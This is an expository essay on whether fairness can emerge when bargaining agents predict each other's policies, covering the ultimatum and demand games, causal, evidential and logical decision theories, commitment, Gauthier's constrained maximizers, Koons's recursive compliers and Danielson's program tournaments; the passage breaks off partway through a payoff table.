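# Whether fairness can emerge from agents modelling each other's policies in bargaining

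## Bargaining, policies and prediction: the question stated

Bargaining is how two or more parties settle the division of a gain that they can only make together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has covered bargaining since the mid-twentieth century, and moral philosophers took it up soon afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite used a bargaining model in a 1954 Cambridge lecture to argue for one particular way of sharing a resource between two claimants. Some of the later work concerns prediction. People often decide how to treat someone by guessing how that person would respond, so a settled readiness to refuse bad terms can change the terms a person is offered. Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether this gives a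 self-interested agent a reason to care about fairness, and whether it could ever show which division is fair.

### Two games and a used car

Most of the discussion relies on two small games. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides $10 for two strangers to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers a split. If the other, the responder, accepts it, both collect their shares. If she refuses, both get nothing. They play once, anonymously, with no counter-offers. In the demand game, both players name a share of the $10 at the same time. If the two demands total $10 or less, each player receives what she asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

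The same problem arises outside the laboratory wherever no competitive market sets the price of a trade. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a used car. The only seller in town values the car at $5,000, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. A sale creates $3,000 of value, and any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both of them better off. The seller gains $1 at the lowest of these prices and $2,999 at the highest, and the buyer gains the rest. A buyer who offers $5,300 and refuses to go higher is in effect a proposer offering $1 out of $10, since he leaves the seller a tenth of the gain.

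The disagreement point is what the parties receive if they reach no agreement. In the two $10 games, each player gets zero, and in the car sale, the seller keeps her car and the buyer keeps his money. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two people who both claim a whole bottle of wine come to blows, and each ends up worse off than if she had left the bottle to the other. The disagreement point can also favour one side. In Braithwaite's game, a clash was the worst outcome for one player, Luke, but only a poor one for the other, Matthew, so Matthew could press for better terms by threatening it.

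The Pareto boundary is the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. When two people divide $10, it contains every split that uses the whole sum, including $9 and $1 as well as $5 and $5. It excludes every refusal, and also a pair of demands for $4 and $5, which wastes a dollar. Efficiency therefore gives the car's owner and her buyer a reason to agree on some price, but it doesn't favor any particular one.

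A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Demands of $5 and $5 are an equilibrium of the demand game, because a player who asked for more would cause a clash and one who asked for less would get less. Demands of $7 and $3, or $9 and $1, are equilibria for the same reason. Even $10 and $10 is an equilibrium, since both players get nothing and neither can get more by changing only her own demand.

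### Why "equal gains" is not yet a defined idea

Dollars are a rough measure of what people get out of a bargain, because people care about dollars to different degrees. Game theorists instead use utility, a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out the idea for two bargainers, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of measuring utility through choices between gambles. Suppose a person prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to no car, and that no car has a utility of 0 and the Cadillac a utility of 1. If he finds a guaranteed Buick exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the Cadillac and a 20 per cent chance of no car, the Buick has a utility of 0.8 for him. Unlike a ranking, these numbers show how much risk he would take to get the better car.

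These utilities have no common unit across people. The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, and if a function *u* fits a person's choices, so does *au* + *b*, for any number *b* and any positive *a*. Nash removed part of this freedom by setting both bargainers' utilities to zero at the disagreement point, but *a* can still be chosen separately for each of them.

The most natural notion of a fair bargain, that both sides gain equally, depends on the units used to measure each player's utility. Suppose that each player's utility in the $10 game rises in proportion to her money. If both players' utility is measured at one unit per dollar, the gains are equal when each gets $5. If the responder's is measured at four units per dollar instead, the gains are equal when the proposer gets $8 and the responder gets $2, because each then has eight units. The responder would still make the same choices among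 the same gambles, so nothing about her has changed. Until somebody gives a reason to prefer one pair of units to the other, "equal gains" does not determine a division.

Equal profits in money don't show whether a sale benefits both parties equally. A price of $6,500 for the car gives each party a profit of $1,500, and Nash himself arrived at equal money profits for cases in which each person's utility is roughly linear in money. But the sale may not do as much for a seller who is behind on her rent as for a buyer who will hardly notice the expense, or it may do more. Preference rankings alone provide even less information. Two people who both prefer more cake to less rank the possible slices in the same order, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out, so their rankings cannot distinguish the hungry one from the one who has just had lunch.

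Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) proved that if the bargaining process satisfies certain plausible axioms, then the bargainers must be comparing utilities between persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who use game theory hold that anyone who privileges one way of scaling people's utilities is already making a moral judgement. If they are right, a theorist who hopes to derive fairness from self-interest cannot simply assume a common scale, because she would be assuming part of her conclusion.

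### Acts, policies and the dispute over rational choice

An act is what an agent does in the situation it is actually in, while a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent would do in every situation it might face, including those that never arise. The responder's act is to accept or refuse the offer in front of her, and her policy is a list of replies, one for each offer she might receive. If offers come in whole dollars from $1 to $9, there are 512 such lists, including "accept $4 or more, refuse anything less".

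The distinction matters once an agent can predict another's policy. A proposer who foresees the responder's list of replies chooses his offer accordingly. If he offers $4 because he knows she would reject $3, her reply to $3 has shaped the outcome even though he never offers $3. In mutual modelling, each agent predicts the other's policy and acts on the prediction. It may do so by simulating the other, proving things about it, watching it, or drawing inferences from other knowledge.

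Should a rational agent choose the best act or the best policy? Decision theorists have argued over related questions since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and she has since gone.

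The rival theories all score an option by multiplying the utility of each outcome by a probability and adding up the results. According to Arbital, they differ in which probability they use.

Causal decision theory (CDT) weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if one performed the act, given everything that is already settled. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. Whatever the chance that it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. The CDT agent therefore takes both and, because the predictor predicted this, typically leaves with $1,000.

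Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given the news that one has performed the act. An agent should expect $990,000 on average if she learns that she left box A behind and $11,000 if she learns that she took both boxes, so under EDT she takes only box B.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure and takes into account how that output affects those who predict the procedure. Its best-known member is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) also defends it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but if someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336.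 In Newcomb's problem, an LDT agent therefore does not treat "I take both boxes, and a competent predictor foresaw one" as a real possibility, and she takes only box B.

Here LDT and EDT agree on the act, but they disagree where a correlation involves no model of the agent. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An LDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on what she decides.

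Suppose now that box B is transparent as well, and that the predictor fills it only if she foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, will still leave box A behind. An agent who walks in and sees the million takes both boxes if she follows CDT, as before. She does the same if she follows EDT, because she already knows that box B is full, and leaving $1,000 behind would not be evidence of any further gain. But agents who reason in either way will hardly ever see a full box. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed its situation, and beforehand "take only box B if it is full" looks best by a wide margin. The page *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work began, credits the idea to Wei Dai and defines the best policy as the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior beliefs. Arbital's *Updateless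 decision theories* distinguishes versions of LDT that are updateless from versions that are not. The distinction matters a good deal for bargaining, since the responder in an ultimatum game has also seen the offer before she replies. Offered $1, CDT and EDT agents accept, while an updateless agent may refuse.

Many philosophers think that this gets rationality wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent who sees both sums should take both, since she is then certain of an extra $1,000. He does not think it counts against her choice that people who irrationally take one box tend to end up rich. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly objects that the theory sometimes favours an option that is certain to be worse than another available one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, not to the thinking behind it, so anyone can collect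 the million by predictably taking one box. This reply has some force in bargaining, because a proposer who fits his offer to the answer he expects is pursuing his own gain, not rewarding bad reasoning. It does less to answer Schwarz's point about what to do once the offer has been made.

### Three senses of fairness and two questions

The word "fair" has three meanings here. An agent may insist on being treated fairly, as a responder does when she turns down $1. An agent may treat others fairly, as a proposer does when he could have kept $9 but offers $5. And a division may itself be fair, whoever proposed it and whatever the motive. One can easily occur without another. A proposer may offer $5 only because he fears a refusal. If the proposer knows that a responder will refuse anything under $9, she gets $9 in the same way that a more modest responder gets $5, and most people would call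 the result unfair.

One question about prediction concerns enforcement, the means of making an agreed outcome stable against cheating. Does having its policy predicted by others give a purely selfish agent a reason to insist on fair terms, and to offer them? The question belongs to what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called the Reconciliation Project, the long series of attempts to show that prudence requires moral conduct or at least permits it. Its standard opponent is the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant once the other side has kept its part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers to him into appeals to goods that only the just can enjoy, such as a clear conscience, appeals to the sanctions of other people, and proposals to revise the theory of rational choice. In a single anonymous round of the ultimatum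 game, a player who feels no guilt also has no sanction to fear afterwards, so only the third kind of answer remains. The encyclopedia judges it to have been the least influential of the three.

The other question is whether prediction also determines which terms are fair. This is a problem of selection, the choice of one outcome among the many that could be enforced. A reason to refuse anything below one's due is not much use without a way to determine what is due. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on game theory for artificial agents, treat selection as a problem in its own right. They observe that agents may sustain cooperation by meeting repeatedly or by reading each other's code, but that these methods allow many equilibria and do not make clear which one to play. If each player then picks an equilibrium that is a little better for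 itself than for the others, the resulting combination may not be an equilibrium.

The used car example shows how this can happen between people of good will. An agent's fair point is the outcome on the Pareto boundary that the agent regards as the fair division. Suppose the seller's fair point is a price of $6,700 and the buyer's is $6,300, both are sincere, and each has a policy of refusing anything worse for themselves than their own fair point. Even if each predicts the other perfectly, the car isn't sold and the $3,000 of value is never created.

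## How a predicted refusal changes the offer

The car sale fell through because both parties had fixed, incompatible policies. The effect of prediction is easier to follow when only one party's policy shapes what the other does, as the ultimatum game allows. Suppose offers come in whole dollars from $1 to $9, both players care only about their own money, and each knows how the other makes decisions.

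### What each kind of responder receives

A CDT responder accepts an offer of $1, because nothing she does now can alter it and refusing would cost her a dollar. An EDT responder accepts too. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Ultimatum Game* that she has already seen the offer, so her decision gives her no new evidence about its size.

A proposer who knows the responder will accept as little as $1 offers $1 and keeps $9, whichever decision theory he follows, including LDT. Yudkowsky describes how an LDT proposer who works by proof would reach this offer. The proposer first looks for a proof that some offer earns him $10 and fails to find one, then looks for a proof that some offer earns him $9 and finds that offering $1 does.

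An updateless responder chooses a whole policy, so she considers how that policy affects the offer. Suppose the proposer follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can simulate her. He simulates her response to every offer from $1 to $9 and finds that she refuses everything below $9. He treats her policy as a fixed part of his environment. He gets $1 if he offers $9 and nothing if he offers less, so he offers $9.

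### The best threshold

The same result follows when the responder chooses among thresholds. Let *t* be the lowest offer she accepts. A proposer who foresees *t* keeps 10 − *t* dollars by offering *t*. He would keep less if he offered more, and nothing if he offered less, because she would refuse. He therefore offers *t*, so a threshold of $5 earns her $5 and a threshold of $9 earns her $9. At $10 the proposer would gain nothing from an agreement, so she could no longer count on getting one.

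A more complicated policy would not help the responder. Of the 512 possible lists of replies, one consists entirely of refusals. With any of the other 511, the proposer picks the lowest offer the responder accepts, so her answers to higher offers don't affect the outcome.

This explains why a readiness to refuse can benefit the responder, but it doesn't support an even split. She receives another dollar for each extra dollar she insists on, and this is as true above $5 as below it. In the used car example, if the buyer foresees that the seller will refuse anything under $7,700, the seller gets $7,700, which gives her nine tenths of the gain.

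Economists can derive the same result without a new theory of rationality by letting the responder announce her threshold. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied a game over €12 in which the proposer receives €2 and the responder nothing if they fail to agree. In one version, the responder commits to a minimum, which the proposer sees before making his offer. If both players are self-interested and settle ties in favour of agreement, she should commit to €10, the whole gain from the deal. In the experiment, responders committed to only about half of the €12 or a little more, and these demands were significantly less aggressive than proposers' offers in an ordinary ultimatum game.

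The way proposers behave may make such restraint sensible. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2006) let proposers find out the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. In theory, proposers should have looked and then offered that minimum, which would have given responders the largest share. A substantial proportion chose not to look, and most of those who looked refused to offer more than half. If a proposer will never offer more than half, a responder who sets a threshold of $9 earns nothing, and the best threshold is $5. But that limit comes from the proposer's own policy, whereas the derivation assumed that he would accept any profit.

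A policy that the other side takes as given is also valuable outside the ultimatum game. Arbital gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player $2 a round, mutual defection earns each $1, and a lone defector earns $3 while her partner earns nothing. An LDT player lets her partner know that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as he cooperates in all of them, and that she will defect forever if he does not. A CDT partner goes along with this because it earns him $4 every three rounds, compared with $3 once both are defecting. The LDT player earns $7 over the same three rounds.

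### When the proposer may misread the responder

Human proposers don't read policies perfectly. Suppose the proposer reads the responder's policy with probability *a* and otherwise offers $1. A responder who accepts everything gets $1 either way. A responder with a threshold of $5 gets $5 when he reads her policy and nothing when he doesn't, so she averages 5*a* dollars. She earns more than the responder who accepts everything if he reads her policy more than one time in five. If he reads it half the time, she averages $2.50.

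In general, if the proposer predicts the responder's threshold correctly with probability *a*, a threshold of *t* dollars earns her *ta* on average. This beats accepting everything, which earns $1, when *a* exceeds 1/*t*. A threshold of $9 therefore does better once the proposer is right more than one time in nine. The most extreme demand needs the least accuracy, so prediction errors of this kind don't moderate it.

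The result is different if the proposer makes a better offer when he can't predict her threshold. Suppose he then offers $5, as people in his town usually do. A threshold of $5 earns her $5 with certainty, while a threshold of $9 earns her 9*a* on average, which is more only if *a* exceeds five ninths. A custom of offering half therefore discourages extreme demands where prediction is poor, but this doesn't explain the custom itself.

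Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, found a similar dependence on accuracy in an evolutionary model. Responders obtain a larger share the more likely proposers are to learn their thresholds correctly, and the less proposers pay for the information. Each proposer would like reliable information about his responder, but in the long run it makes proposers as a group worse off. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) describe the same mechanism from the responder's side, using a model adapted from earlier work. A responder who refuses an offer still loses the money offered, but if proposers can find out how low they can go, a responder who accepts less than others do may also receive lower offers.

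A proposer who cannot tell one responder from another may still know how common refusal is. Suppose a fraction *f* of responders refuse anything under $5 and the rest accept $1. Offering $1 earns him 9(1 − *f*) dollars on average, while offering $5 earns him $5 for certain, so he does better with $5 when *f* exceeds four ninths. Likewise, according to Arbital, a CDT proposer will raise his offer if he thinks the responder is likely enough to follow LDT.

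In that case, though, no single responder's policy changes the offer. A CDT responder would accept any offer and leave it to others to refuse. An LDT responder would do the same, unless she thought many of the others reasoned as she did, so that her decision also determined theirs. Arbital defends voting in large elections on the same grounds.

### Reputation, commitment and useful irrationality

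Economists explained profitable refusals long before anyone proposed LDT. One explanation is that a responder who expects to bargain again turns down $1 today to build a reputation that leads later proposers to offer more. A CDT agent can do this too, because the refusal causes the better offers.

Reputation can explain a refusal only when there is an audience. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a negotiator can stake his reputation on standing firm only if both his opening offer and the final outcome are public. A union with many negotiations ahead of it can use this tactic against a company that deals with no other union, but the company can't convincingly do the same. In a single anonymous game, a CDT responder gains no reputation by refusing, so she accepts $1.

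Arbital treats reputation as a way to make one's decision procedure public. On this view, past refusals help because they let the next proposer predict the responder's reply, which he could in principle also learn from a frank conversation or a general knowledge of people. Suppose a responder has refused low offers for years and now plays a final game that nobody else will hear about. If she refused only to get better offers later, she now accepts $1, and a proposer who understands her motive offers $1. If she refuses low offers as a matter of policy, a proposer who understands this will offer more.

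Schelling's main subject was commitment, which means deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom to choose. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he will refuse. If she would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, she accepts that price. A commitment that the other side can see secures the price in the range that most favours the person who made it, just as a foreseen threshold of $9 does.

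Such a commitment is useless if the seller has already bound herself to $19,000. She can also try to undo it by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

A CDT responder can use a commitment device in the ultimatum game. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online essay, describes a game over $100 in which the responder promises a friend $10,000 if she accepts anything less than $99.99. The proposer then does best to offer $99.99 and keep a cent. A private vow to throw her money away after accepting a low offer would not work, because she would have no incentive to carry it out once she had accepted.

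The timing of a CDT responder's decision determines how much of the LDT responder's success she can copy. The table assumes that the proposer follows CDT, predicts reliably and meets any threshold up to $9.

| When the responder decides | CDT | EDT | Updateless LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposer makes his forecast, by a binding announcement | Refuses less than $9 | Refuses less than $9 | Refuses less than $9 |
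| After he has put an offer in a sealed envelope, before she opens it | Accepts anything | Refuses less than $9 | Refuses less than $9 |
| After she has opened the envelope and found $1 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

The sealed envelope works like the opaque box B in Newcomb's problem, and the open envelope works like the transparent one, so the theories disagree here in the same cases.

A CDT agent with a binding device can therefore do as well as an LDT agent whenever she can use it before the forecast. If the proposer based his forecast on a personality test she sat last year, binding herself today would not change his offer, so she has no reason to do it. The device may also be expensive. In Arbital's example from Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay $10 beforehand for a gunman who threatens to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor had left, she would pay another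 $10 to send the gunman away. An LDT agent never wants to bind her later self like this. Arbital notes, however, that a visible commitment is still useful in real life, where others may not know how she reasons.

LDT also claims that refusing is rational even after the $1 has been offered, which defenders of CDT deny. They can say that refusing is irrational but that a person benefits from being known as someone who would refuse. Schelling imagines a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

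Yudkowsky objects that this account of "useful irrationality" doesn't determine how much a responder should demand. If refusing $1 is profitable, the responder could demand $9 as easily as $5. That is true, but a responder using logical decision theory (LDT) also demands $9 from a proposer using causal decision theory (CDT). The objection favours LDT only if LDT agents would demand less from each other, which has yet to be shown.

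LDT gives clearer guidance than mere stubbornness about when to accept a bad offer. Refusing benefits the responder by changing the proposer's forecast, so it gains nothing when the proposer makes no forecast. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a machine that offers everyone 5 per cent without any thought, which even an updateless responder should accept. Yudkowsky similarly says that nobody should turn down a field's harvest because it is unfairly small. People seem to make a related distinction. He cites a 2003 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were far more willing to accept $2 if the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

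### Two LDT agents

The derivation of the $9 threshold assumed that the proposer takes the responder's policy as given and chooses his best offer in response. But an updateless LDT proposer can also reason about policies. If he would give in to a responder who holds out for $9, she has a reason to hold out, so he may do better with a policy of never offering more than $1. If she takes that policy as given, she can earn at most $1 and should accept it.

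Yudkowsky considers summarising LDT as the rule "Do what you would have precommitted to do". He says the game between two agents following this rule seems to turn into precommitment warfare, in which neither has an obvious advantage or a way to commit "logically first". If both adopt the extreme policy, they get nothing. But for every amount from $1 to $9, a proposer who always offers exactly that amount and a responder who refuses anything less are each doing the best they can against the other.

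Another online essay, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, uses the demand game to show that an LDT agent can expect at most $5 against another. The game is the same for both players, so two agents with the same procedure must do equally well on average, and they have at most $10 between them. The essay then replaces one of the agents with a rock with "$9" painted on it. The remaining agent knows that nothing will change the rock's demand, so it asks for $1 and the rock gets $9.

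The essay concludes that no decision procedure does best in every game. If a procedure gives in to the rock, the rock earns more against it than a copy of the procedure could. If it does not always give in, it earns less against the rock than a player who asks for $1. Commenters replied that this comparison is rigged, because the LDT agent gives in to a natural rock but would refuse the same demand from a robot that someone had built to imitate one. Payoffs then depend on how a player came to make its choice as well as on the choice itself. This difference in treatment matters for bargaining because giving in to a demand for $9 is sensible if the demand would have been there anyway, but if someone adopted the demand because it would work, the other player's willingness to give in was the reason to adopt it.

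Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a formal solution for two LDT agents from scratch in any plausible system. Arbital adds that it may well be impossible to derive a standard of fairness this way. Arbital's formula for LDT, in which an agent compares policies by their results, also has a fault. If a cleverer opponent has arranged to punish every policy except surrender, the agent surrenders because that gives the best result. Arbital describes this as contrary to the spirit of the theory and lists a general remedy as an open problem. Yudkowsky informally suggests that a responder should refuse low offers only some of the time, but he assumes her idea of a fair share rather than deriving it.

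Chlaß and Miettinen have since derived a single outcome for a related game, in which both players may commit themselves at the same time before the proposer makes his offer. Any two commitments that exactly use up the €12 form an equilibrium, provided the proposer keeps at least €2. But he gains nothing by committing, since he can wait, see what the responder has demanded and offer exactly that. If he has any doubt about her demand, waiting is safer. She should therefore demand €10, as she should when only she can commit. This does not settle the case of two LDT agents, because it relies on the proposer being able to adapt to her demand afterwards. The resulting split is also uneven, although in the laboratory both proposers and responders committed to about half.

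*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives an informal argument for an even split, but the argument only gives players a reason to have matching policies. It starts from the fact that anyone might end up in either role, so she should choose a policy for both and expect the other player to have chosen in much the same way. Two people who make extreme demands in both roles get nothing, while two who offer $50 out of $100 and refuse anything less always reach a deal. But two people who offer $30 and refuse anything less also always reach a deal, and each still averages $50 over the two roles. The same is true of any other amount, as long as both players use it. They would need a further reason to single out $50, such as a dislike of risk or the fact that most people think of an even split first. One commenter claimed to have shown mathematically that the even split was the only stable equilibrium,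 but later withdrew the claim because its assumptions were wrong.

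## Whether treating others fairly pays when they can read one's character

In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer has a reason to be generous only while the responder might refuse. Hobbes's Foole deals with someone who has already done her part and has nothing left to refuse, so he lacks that reason to keep his word. David Gauthier replied in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that someone who would break his word at that point will probably show it beforehand, and that people will therefore leave him out of agreements he would have profited from.

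### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

Gauthier's test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two people play only once. On a scale from 0 to 1, each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player 1/3 more than cooperating. If both defect for this reason, they get 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3.

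*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces how Gauthier gets from the Foole to two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer does whatever gets her the most, given what she expects from others. A constrained maximizer does her part in a joint plan if the plan would give a fair and nearly efficient result when everyone follows it, and if she actually expects to do better by it than if everyone went their own way. Gauthier measures fairness by minimax relative concession, which keeps the largest proportional concession anyone makes as small as possible. If either condition fails, the constrained maximizer behaves like a straightforward one, so she defects against people she expects to defect.

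A constrained maximizer cooperates even in some cases where a merely prudent agent would defect. Suppose two people play ten rounds and know that the tenth is the last. A straightforward maximizer may cooperate for a while to keep his partner cooperating, but he defects in the tenth round. A constrained maximizer cooperates in the tenth round too, if she expects her partner to. She also keeps her side of a bargain when she has already seen her partner keep his. An EDT agent would defect in that situation, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about his.

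Gauthier argues that even a selfish person has reason to become a constrained maximizer. He assumes that a rational person pursues whatever she wants, which need not include anyone else's welfare. He also assumes that she can change how she makes decisions, which Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes as human decision-making machinery being plastic. Finally, Gauthier assumes that the people she meets have a reasonable chance of telling whether she is constrained, and that none of them will hold back for someone who won't hold back in return. A person who really is constrained therefore gets more chances to cooperate than one who isn't, and these chances are valuable even to a selfish person. To answer the Foole, Gauthier also needs the premise that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on it.

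The case for constraint is easy to make if characters are fully transparent. A constrained maximizer then gets 2/3 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 1/3 when she meets a straightforward maximizer, while a straightforward maximizer always gets 1/3. Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier makes the weaker assumption that they are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

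### How visible a character has to be

Under translucency, a constrained maximizer risks trusting the wrong person. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for another constrained maximizer and he exploits her. Mutual defection gives each person 1/3, which is the baseline that the two dispositions add to or subtract from.

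A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 when she meets and recognises one of her own kind, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. Her average payoff is

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he takes in a constrained one, so he averages

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first amount is larger when *rp* exceeds (1 + *r*)*q*, or in other words when

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

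If half the population is constrained, *p*/*q* must exceed 3. Constrained maximizers who recognise each other 60 per cent of the time must then trust fewer than 20 per cent of the straightforward maximizers they meet. The threshold is higher when cooperation is worth less. If mutual cooperation gave each player 1/2 instead of 2/3, the ratio would have to exceed 6 in the same population.

Gauthier's calculation assumes that two constrained maximizers who fail to recognise each other both defect. But one may trust the other without being trusted in return, and then she gets 0 and the other gets 1. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation and examining which values the measures of translucency can take. In a simple version, each constrained maximizer judges each person she meets correctly with probability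 *a*, independently of how the other judges her. Constraint is then the better policy if *a* exceeds (1 + *r*)/(1 + 2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Or each must judge correctly more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% of the time |
| 50% | 3 | 75% of the time |
| 25% | 5 | 83% of the time |
| 10% | 11 | 92% of the time |

Constraint is hardest to justify where it is rare. A lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose by trusting people. If everyone judges others' dispositions correctly 75 per cent of the time, constraint is advantageous only when more than half the population is already constrained. Franssen argues on related grounds that Gauthier has not shown constraint to be a rational strategic choice. Gauthier's argument works for one person who enters a population of simple rule-followers, whose dispositions she can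 treat as given. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, she can't take the proportion of constrained maximizers for granted, and if nobody is constrained, no one has a reason to be the first to change.

The economist Ken Binmore doubted that dispositions are visible enough for this argument to work. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he called it the fallacy of the transparent disposition. The argument requires that people can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see they have done so, and he thought neither plausible for ordinary people. The inequality gives this doubt some support, because a straightforward maximizer who learns to look sincere raises *q*, and he has more reason to learn this as looking sincere becomes more profitable.

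A defender of Gauthier can reply that he never assumed transparency, and that friends, colleagues and neighbours often know each other well enough to judge character correctly three times out of four. But much of what they know comes from watching each other in situations where decent behaviour was in their interest anyway. Someone who sees a player cooperate for nine rounds of a ten-round game can't tell whether that player is a constrained maximizer or a patient straightforward one. Occasions when the player could have cheated safely are better evidence, but other people rarely learn about those. Binmore's objection is weaker for agents that can inspect each other directly, as some computer programs can.

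### Keeping only fair bargains

An agent can be trustworthy without being fair. As Koons observes, the argument so far supports keeping one's side of any mutually profitable deal, and that includes a split of $9 and $1. Gauthier distinguishes two ways of being trustworthy. A broad complier joins and honours any deal that leaves her better off than no cooperation. A narrow complier does so only if the deal gives her at least a fair share. In the ultimatum game, a broad complier accepts $1, while a narrow complier who considers $5 a fair share refuses it.

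Gauthier argues that if it were rational to be a broad complier, it would be rational for others to cooperate only when they got most of the gains, and broad compliers would get very little from every deal. Someone who insists on most of the gains finds no partners among narrow compliers, so he does better to settle for a fair share. A narrow complier's own policy only sets a minimum for her own share, and she treats others fairly because they would refuse anything less.

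According to Koons, the philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a flaw in this reasoning. Narrow compliers face the same free-rider problem as responders whom a proposer can't tell apart, because each does better by letting others refuse unfair terms.

Koons illustrates the problem with three people who can cooperate in pairs or all together. If all three cooperate on fair terms, each gets 5. If the first two are narrow compliers and the third is greedy, he gets 0 because nobody will deal with him, and the other two get 2 each by cooperating on their own. If one of them becomes a broad complier, she can deal with both of the others and gets 3, while the greedy person gets 4. He would still do better by being fair, since he would then get 5. But if both of the first two become broad compliers, he gets 6 by being greedy, and they get 3 each. So one of them can safely become a broad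 complier as long as the other stays narrow. She loses nothing by doing so if the third person is fair, and she gains if he is greedy.

Koons proposes excluding the free riders as well. His "recursively narrow" complier joins a scheme only if she gets at least a fair share and everyone else in it is recursively narrow too. The definition is circular, but he shows it can be built up in levels. Level 0 consists of ordinary narrow compliers. Level 1 consists of those who deal only on fair terms and only with people at level 0, level 2 consists of those who deal only with people at level 1, and so on. A fully recursive complier satisfies the condition at every level.

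This changes the incentives in the three-person game. If everyone is recursively narrow, a person who switches to broad compliance lowers her payoff from 5 to 0, because the other two stop dealing with her. But two greedy people and one broad complier are also in equilibrium, with payoffs of 4, 4 and 1. The broad complier would get nothing if she alone became narrow. Koons's remedy therefore shows how a fair society could last, but it doesn't give a person in an unfair one a reason to become narrow.

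Narrow compliance also works for any standard of fairness. Koons points out that there are infinitely many recursively narrow dispositions, one for each idea of a fair share. People who all regard a split of $7 and $3 as fair can exclude dissenters just as effectively as people who all favour an even split. Narrow compliance lets agents enforce a standard they share, but Gauthier has to find that standard elsewhere.

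### Danielson's programs

The idea of shutting out overly tolerant cooperators also appears in Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992). Danielson turned dispositions like these into computer programs and ran them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games. He found that some programs with moral constraints could outperform amoral ones. Because one program can test how another would respond, it can tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one before it moves.

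Four programs are enough to show his main result. One always cooperates and one always defects. The conditional cooperator, the closest of the four to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its own cooperation is both necessary and sufficient to secure the other's, so it defects against a program that would have cooperated anyway. With Gauthier's payoffs, each program would earn the following in a single round against each of the others and against a copy of itself.

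| Program | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
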